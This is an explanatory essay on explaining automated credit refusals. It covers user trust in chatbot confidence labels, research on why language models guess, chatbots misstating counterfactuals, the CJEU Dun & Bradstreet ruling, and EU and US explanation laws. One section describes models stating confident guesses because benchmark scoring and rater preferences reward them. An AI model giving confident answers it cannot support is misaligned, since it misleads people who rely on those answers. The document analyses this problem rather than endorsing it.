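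The answers in that experiment came from a 2023 chatbot, but later work also finds that people struggle to use stated confidence. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,151 American adults, run in June 2025. Each person saw one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, and many also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as "85%" or "30%". They rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence ones 3.62. Right answers got 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, although one wrong answer gave a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug five times too high.

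These are ratings rather than decisions, and people who read one answer in a survey have little reason to study the label beneath it. Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest another explanation for the weak effect. Some took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check again. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Warren and colleagues suggest explaining what the figure represents and where it comes from. For example, the phone company's chatbot could display, "When we tested answers with this label, 85 of every 100 were right."

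People can also manage without the label if they have something to check. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. In the same study, people relied less on wrong answers when they were given sources or when the explanation was inconsistent. The phone chatbot could link to the payment record as its source.

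### Why models guess

Chatbots express little doubt, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers train and test them. They compare a language model to a student in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with a 10% chance of being right should guess, because a guess earns 0.1 points on average. Most tests of language models use this kind of marking. A model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure therefore scores lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses, and developers compete on these scores.

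The errors start earlier, in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained on error-free text would still make some false statements. Facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, are the clearest case. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but the way its answers are marked discourages that.

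The proposed remedy is to change how the main tests are scored, because a few extra tests for false statements wouldn't outweigh all the others. If a right answer earned a point and a wrong one lost a point, a guess with a 10% chance of being right would score −0.8 points on average, and guessing would help only when that chance was above 50%. Developers would then have a reason to build models that decline to answer when their confidence is low.

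Training models on people's ratings of their answers adds to the pressure from marking. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Better tests wouldn't change that preference. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a more pessimistic view, based on a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of false outputs on every possible input. This is compatible with the position of Kalai and colleagues, because the proof counts any mismatch with the truth as a failure, whereas they don't count "I don't know" as an error. They point out that a model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors.

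Such a model would also be useless, so Yona and colleagues want a model to answer even when it is unsure, with wording that reflects how likely it would be to give the same answer again. A customer could then treat a hedged answer as a suggestion to look into. The model would still state an error with confidence if it made that error consistently.

### Putting Shapley values and counterfactuals into words

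In the phone company's case, a separate credit model makes the decision and the chatbot only has to report it. The company can give the chatbot the Shapley values (13.6 points for the missed payment and 6.6 for the high debt) and the counterfactual, and ask it for a friendly explanation. This avoids asking a language model about its own workings, but adds another step where errors can occur.

The chatbot might write, "Your missed payment was the main reason, and clearing your debt would lower your risk to 20.4%." This repeats the mistake of subtracting the debt's Shapley value from 27%. Clearing the debt would actually lower the risk to 12%, which is low enough for the applicant to get a contract. An applicant looking at a bar chart might have asked what the bars meant, but the chatbot's sentence gives them no reason to ask.

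Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, measured how often such errors occur in a similar task. Their tool uses one AI model to describe charts of another model's internal workings. Some charts show how much each word of the input influenced the output, much as Shapley values do for features. The tool then splits its description into separate claims and checks them against the data behind the chart. For the charts of word influence, 181 of 204 claims passed, so about one in nine failed. Across all kinds of chart, 94% passed. The checks aren't perfect, because the model that wrote the text also judges its more abstract claims.

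Eighteen computer science students used the tool and then answered questions about the charts. Novices got 95% right and the most experienced students got everything right. Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that the text helped close the gap between them. The evidence is weak because the questions may have been easy and 18 students are too few to rule out a sizeable effect of experience. Computer science students are also much closer to experts than most phone customers are.

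There is better evidence that explanations in fluent prose increase acceptance. In the experiment with persuasive and narrative explanations described earlier, people followed an AI's predictions more often but did not make better decisions. A true explanation may also fail to show people what to do, as Arunkumar V found when language models explained refusals that had more than one reason.

The phone company's credit model has only four possible predictions, so staff could write and check the refusal letters in advance and have the chatbot only send the right one. With a larger model, the company could let the chatbot write freely but use the credit model to check every claim about what would happen if the applicant's circumstances changed, before the applicant sees it. For the sentence about clearing the debt, the program would compare 20.4% with the model's prediction of 12% and stop the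 message.

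## What the law entitles an affected person to be told

European and American law give some refused applicants a right to an explanation. In the European Union, this right comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. In the United States, lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, and some states are adding rules on automated decisions. None of these laws requires companies to use a readable model, which Rudin proposes, or to tell applicants how uncertain a prediction is.

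### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The leading European ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had judged her not creditworthy in an automated assessment.

CK complained to the Austrian data-protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect and didn't have to tell her more. It had given her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this wasn't enough. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so. It thought the agency had met its obligation, although the agency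 had told CK nothing new. CK challenged the council in the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked the Court of Justice what the law required.

The Vienna court also suspected that the agency's account was untrue. The score the agency disclosed to CK showed very good credit, but according to the actual assessment, she couldn't pay €10 a month. The agency's claim of equal weighting was unclear and didn't explain the refusal.

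An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive her own data, the formula, the value the agency gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to provide a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

### What the Court decided

The case depended on two articles of the GDPR. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under these two exceptions, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful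 information about the logic involved".

Legal scholars had long disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR uses the word only in its preamble. The Court held that it does, because people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. They are therefore entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result.

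The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A company can't meet this requirement by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. It also can't refuse to explain because the system is complicated. The explanation must at least let people understand which of their data the system used.

The Court also gave cautious support to something like a counterfactual explanation. It said the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. The decision remains with the Vienna court, so a company can't assume that every counterfactual explanation will be sufficient.

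The Court held that CK could use her right of access to obtain the credit profile behind the refusal. The agency also had to explain how it arrived at that profile and why the result differed from the one it had given her.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or personal data about other people, must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled that this blanket exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR.

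The procedure could also help to check whether the explanation is true, which CK couldn't do alone. The Court didn't adopt the expert's list of what she should receive or say that she must be able to test the agency's calculation herself. But a regulator or judge who sees the formula can compare it with the explanation.

### Which explanations would satisfy the ruling

The phone company's scorecard comes closest to what the Court described, because it is the procedure the company actually applies and is far from a complex formula. The company would still have to tell the applicant which entries in their record produced the 3 points and that 3 points means a refusal. It could leave out the equation that converts points into a probability, because the equation would add little and make the explanation harder to read.

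Shapley values alone would probably not be enough. They show the applicant which data the model used, but not that the company refuses people only when both facts are true. Like John-Mathews's participants, the applicant would probably struggle to see what would reverse the decision, which would make it hard to contest.

A counterfactual is more promising but can leave out too much. Suppose the letter truthfully says only that the company would have offered a contract if the applicant's debts had been lower. The applicant wouldn't learn that the model had also used a missed payment, and so might never discover that the bank had recorded it by mistake. The letter would fix this by giving one counterfactual for the debts and another for the missed payment, along with both entries in the record.

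The words "actually applied" also put companies that use approximate explanations at risk. LIME's linear model gives applicants with neither problem an impossible default risk of −2.4%, so it clearly isn't the procedure the company uses. A court might still accept a simplified account, since the ruling cites official guidance that companies should find simple ways to describe their criteria. The court should be less willing to accept reasons a chatbot made up after the decision.

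These rights may not apply if an employee genuinely reconsiders each case, because the decision is then not based solely on automated processing. But a company can't always avoid them by having a person make the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving the score relies on it heavily.

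An applicant could ask for the predicted 27% chance of default under the right of access, because it is personal data about them. But the ruling doesn't require the phone company to disclose how well such predictions match real default rates, or that the likely range is as wide as 17% to 37% because the company has few records. The applicant could try to argue that a badly calibrated prediction is inaccurate personal data, but the ruling doesn't address that question, and the right to correct mistaken facts is much clearer.

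### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't. It sets stricter rules for uses it classes as high-risk, including assessments of people's creditworthiness. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Act also created a new right to an explanation. Under Article 86, a person can ask the organisation using a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. This right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

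Article 86 can apply even when a person makes the final decision, so the applicant could still have a right to an explanation if the phone-shop employee saw the 27% before deciding. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so someone refused by a fully automated system would mainly rely on the GDPR.

Article 15 of the Act separately requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, and the developer must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, those instructions must also cover known circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups. This information goes to the organisation that uses the system, and the applicant has no matching right to see it. The organisation receives overall accuracy figures rather than an uncertainty estimate for each person.

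The EU has postponed these duties for high-risk systems. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

It is less clear whether people can already use Article 86. It is in the Act's chapter on remedies, separate from the duties for high-risk systems, and its original start date was 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, so a company could argue that it has no practical effect until the rules for those systems apply. An applicant refused in 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR where it covers the decision.

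The July amendment didn't change Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in a separate bill, rewording Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would make automated refusals easier to justify, but people would keep the right to contest them. The Court based its reasoning in CK's case on that right.

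### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before machine learning became common. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. If the refusal was based on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors.

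These notices are narrower than the explanation the European Court described. The lender must name the factors that counted against the applicant, but the official commentary on Regulation B says the lender doesn't have to explain how or why they did. The lender also doesn't have to say what would reverse the decision.

The lender even has some choice about which reasons to give. For a refusal based on a scoring system, the commentary suggests finding the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either all applicants or those who narrowly passed. If an American lender used the phone company's card, the only applicants who narrowly passed would be those with a missed payment and no high debt.

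| | Missed payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant's points | 2 | 1 |
| Average for all applicants | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Difference from all applicants | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Average for applicants who just pass | 2 | 0 |
| Difference from applicants who just pass | 0 | 1 |

The missed payment is the main reason if the applicant is compared with all applicants, but the debt is the only reason if the comparison is with those who just passed. A notice based on the second comparison could therefore leave out the missed payment. Shapley values depend on the comparison group in the same way.

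### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although a legal challenge by Elon Musk's xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law drops the earlier law's requirement that organisations assess the impact of their systems. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the change to wider concern about overregulation, citing the EU's agreement in May 2026 to delay its own AI Act.

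The Colorado law applies when an automated system materially influences an important decision, even if a person makes the final choice. If the outcome is bad for the consumer, the organisation must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language within 30 days. It must also explain how to get more information, such as the system's name and the kinds and sources of personal data it used. The consumer can then ask how to correct wrong data and request a human review, which the organisation must offer only as far as is commercially reasonable.

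Colorado's law doesn't require organisations to correct predictions or scores. They may also withhold trade secrets if they tell the consumer so, whereas in Europe a regulator or court decides what a company can keep secret. A lender can use its federal notice as the Colorado one only if it also meets Colorado's requirements. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and consumers can't sue under it.

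Developers must tell the organisations that use their systems about known limitations, but, as in the EU, this information doesn't go to the person affected. Human reviewers must have enough information to understand the system's material limitations and the main factors behind its output, and they may not simply default to that output. These rules for reviewers are a sensible attempt to prevent over-reliance, but the experiments described earlier give little reason to think that knowing the main factors lets people spot a wrong prediction.

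The law itself doesn't clearly require the organisation to say why the system scored someone badly. In August, the Colorado Department of Law (2026) proposed rules that would require the organisation to give the principal reasons for the outcome. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) reported that a general reference to internal policies wouldn't be enough under that draft. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October, but the rules weren't final at the end of that month. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that businesses have at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are published.

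California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), people there will be able to find out how a system processed their information and what output it produced, so an applicant could learn the 27%. In many cases businesses must also let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. But the rules cover only larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data, and only systems that substantially replace human decision-making.

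A case like CK's could fall outside both states' rules. Both sets of rules cover financial and lending services, along with fields such as housing, jobs and health care, but neither lists phone contracts. A €10-a-month contract would be covered only if a court or regulator treated it as a form of credit.

### What developers do with an explanation policy

Most of these laws require companies to write explanations that ordinary people can understand. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested how well developers do this when they have a policy to follow. Their 194 participants were graduate students on a course about building machine-learning products, and most had already worked or done research in software or data science. Each spent about eight hours writing explanations for an imaginary device that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic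 retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The explanations included general information, such as a handbook for nurses, and an explanation to the patient of their own result.

In a first experiment, 124 participants received one of six versions of a policy. Some versions were a single sentence asking for clear, plain-language documentation, while others added a detailed list of requirements. Some also gave a purpose, such as preserving people's dignity. Neither the added detail nor the stated purpose made much difference, and participants often claimed to have complied when they clearly hadn't.

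In a second experiment, the other 70 participants all received the detailed policy, and their grades depended on following it. Compliance improved on almost every requirement but often remained low. Only 20% reported which personal data the system had used, which the European Court says people must be able to understand. Across both experiments, only four explanations for patients met the required reading level for 13- and 14-year-olds.

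Nahar and colleagues judged 88% of all solutions likely to be inscrutable to people without expertise in machine learning. Enforcement barely helped, as the figure for the patient explanations was 87.7% in the first experiment and 85.7% in the second. Almost all the patient explanations in the first experiment highlighted parts of the eye image using tools such as LIME and SHAP, but often with no description of what the highlighting meant. One participant printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers.

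A few participants did much better. One told the patient in plain words that the scan showed a serious condition, explained what it could do to their sight, and said they should urgently see a specialist. So the task was possible, but most participants wrote for people like themselves.

The 88% figure is the researchers' own judgement, and no patients or nurses read the explanations. The researchers acknowledge that they may be harsher critics than ordinary users. The participants also had no medical experts to consult and had learned mainly about technical explanation tools, so a company with designers and lawyers might do better. Explaining a refusal based on two familiar facts is also easier than explaining how a neural network processes a photograph. Even so, enforcement had only a small effect, which should concern regulators who plan to check explanations against a list of required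 items.

### What legal experts made of SHAP plots

Lawyers can find the standard explanation tools confusing, so they may not catch explanations that customers can't use. State and colleagues asked experts in the GDPR and automated decisions to imagine advising a bank that had used a random forest to refuse a customer's loan application. Nine experts completed a questionnaire about explanations of the refusal, and the researchers also held six interviews.

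All the experts saw a SHAP plot of the model's most important features overall. They generally found it unclear and of little use to the customer, because it contained nothing about the customer's own case. Eight also saw SHAP plots for the individual decision, and opinions on these were mixed. One expert called them "too difficult for me", and others found them potentially misleading. The experts were evenly divided on whether such plots would let a customer contest the decision.

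The six who saw counterfactuals found them more helpful for understanding the decision, and a small majority thought a customer could use them to contest it. But most didn't think the counterfactuals would be clear to an average customer or show whether the decision was lawful and fair. One said counterfactuals might please customers by showing them how to improve their creditworthiness, but didn't help assess the risk of discrimination. This fits Wachter and colleagues' finding that a counterfactual can leave out race even when the model uses it.

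The study involved too few experts to establish which method complies with the GDPR, and State and colleagues don't claim that any does. The experts also judged only particular displays, so a better design might have changed their minds. Many wanted plain-language text alongside or instead of the plots, and several favoured combining general information about the model with an account of the individual decision.

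### Testing explanations on the people who receive them

Both studies suggest that explanations that the law requires to be clear will often be unclear unless someone tests them on the people they are meant for. Courts can correct individual failures, but slowly. CK, who was refused a €10 contract, was still trying to get an explanation more than five years after an Austrian court first ruled in her favour, and most people in her position would give up much sooner.

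Regulators could ask companies for evidence that their explanations work. The phone company could show its refusal letter to 100 people like its customers, then ask them which facts led to the refusal, what would reverse it and what to do if a record is wrong. It should count correct answers instead of asking whether the letter seemed clear. Testing would cost money, but the company could use the same tested template for thousands of refusals. A small company could use a template that a regulator or trade body had already tested.

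The regulator would also have to check the letter against the model, because people can understand a false explanation. Dun & Bradstreet's statement that it had weighted CK's data equally was short and plainly worded, and might well have passed a comprehension test.
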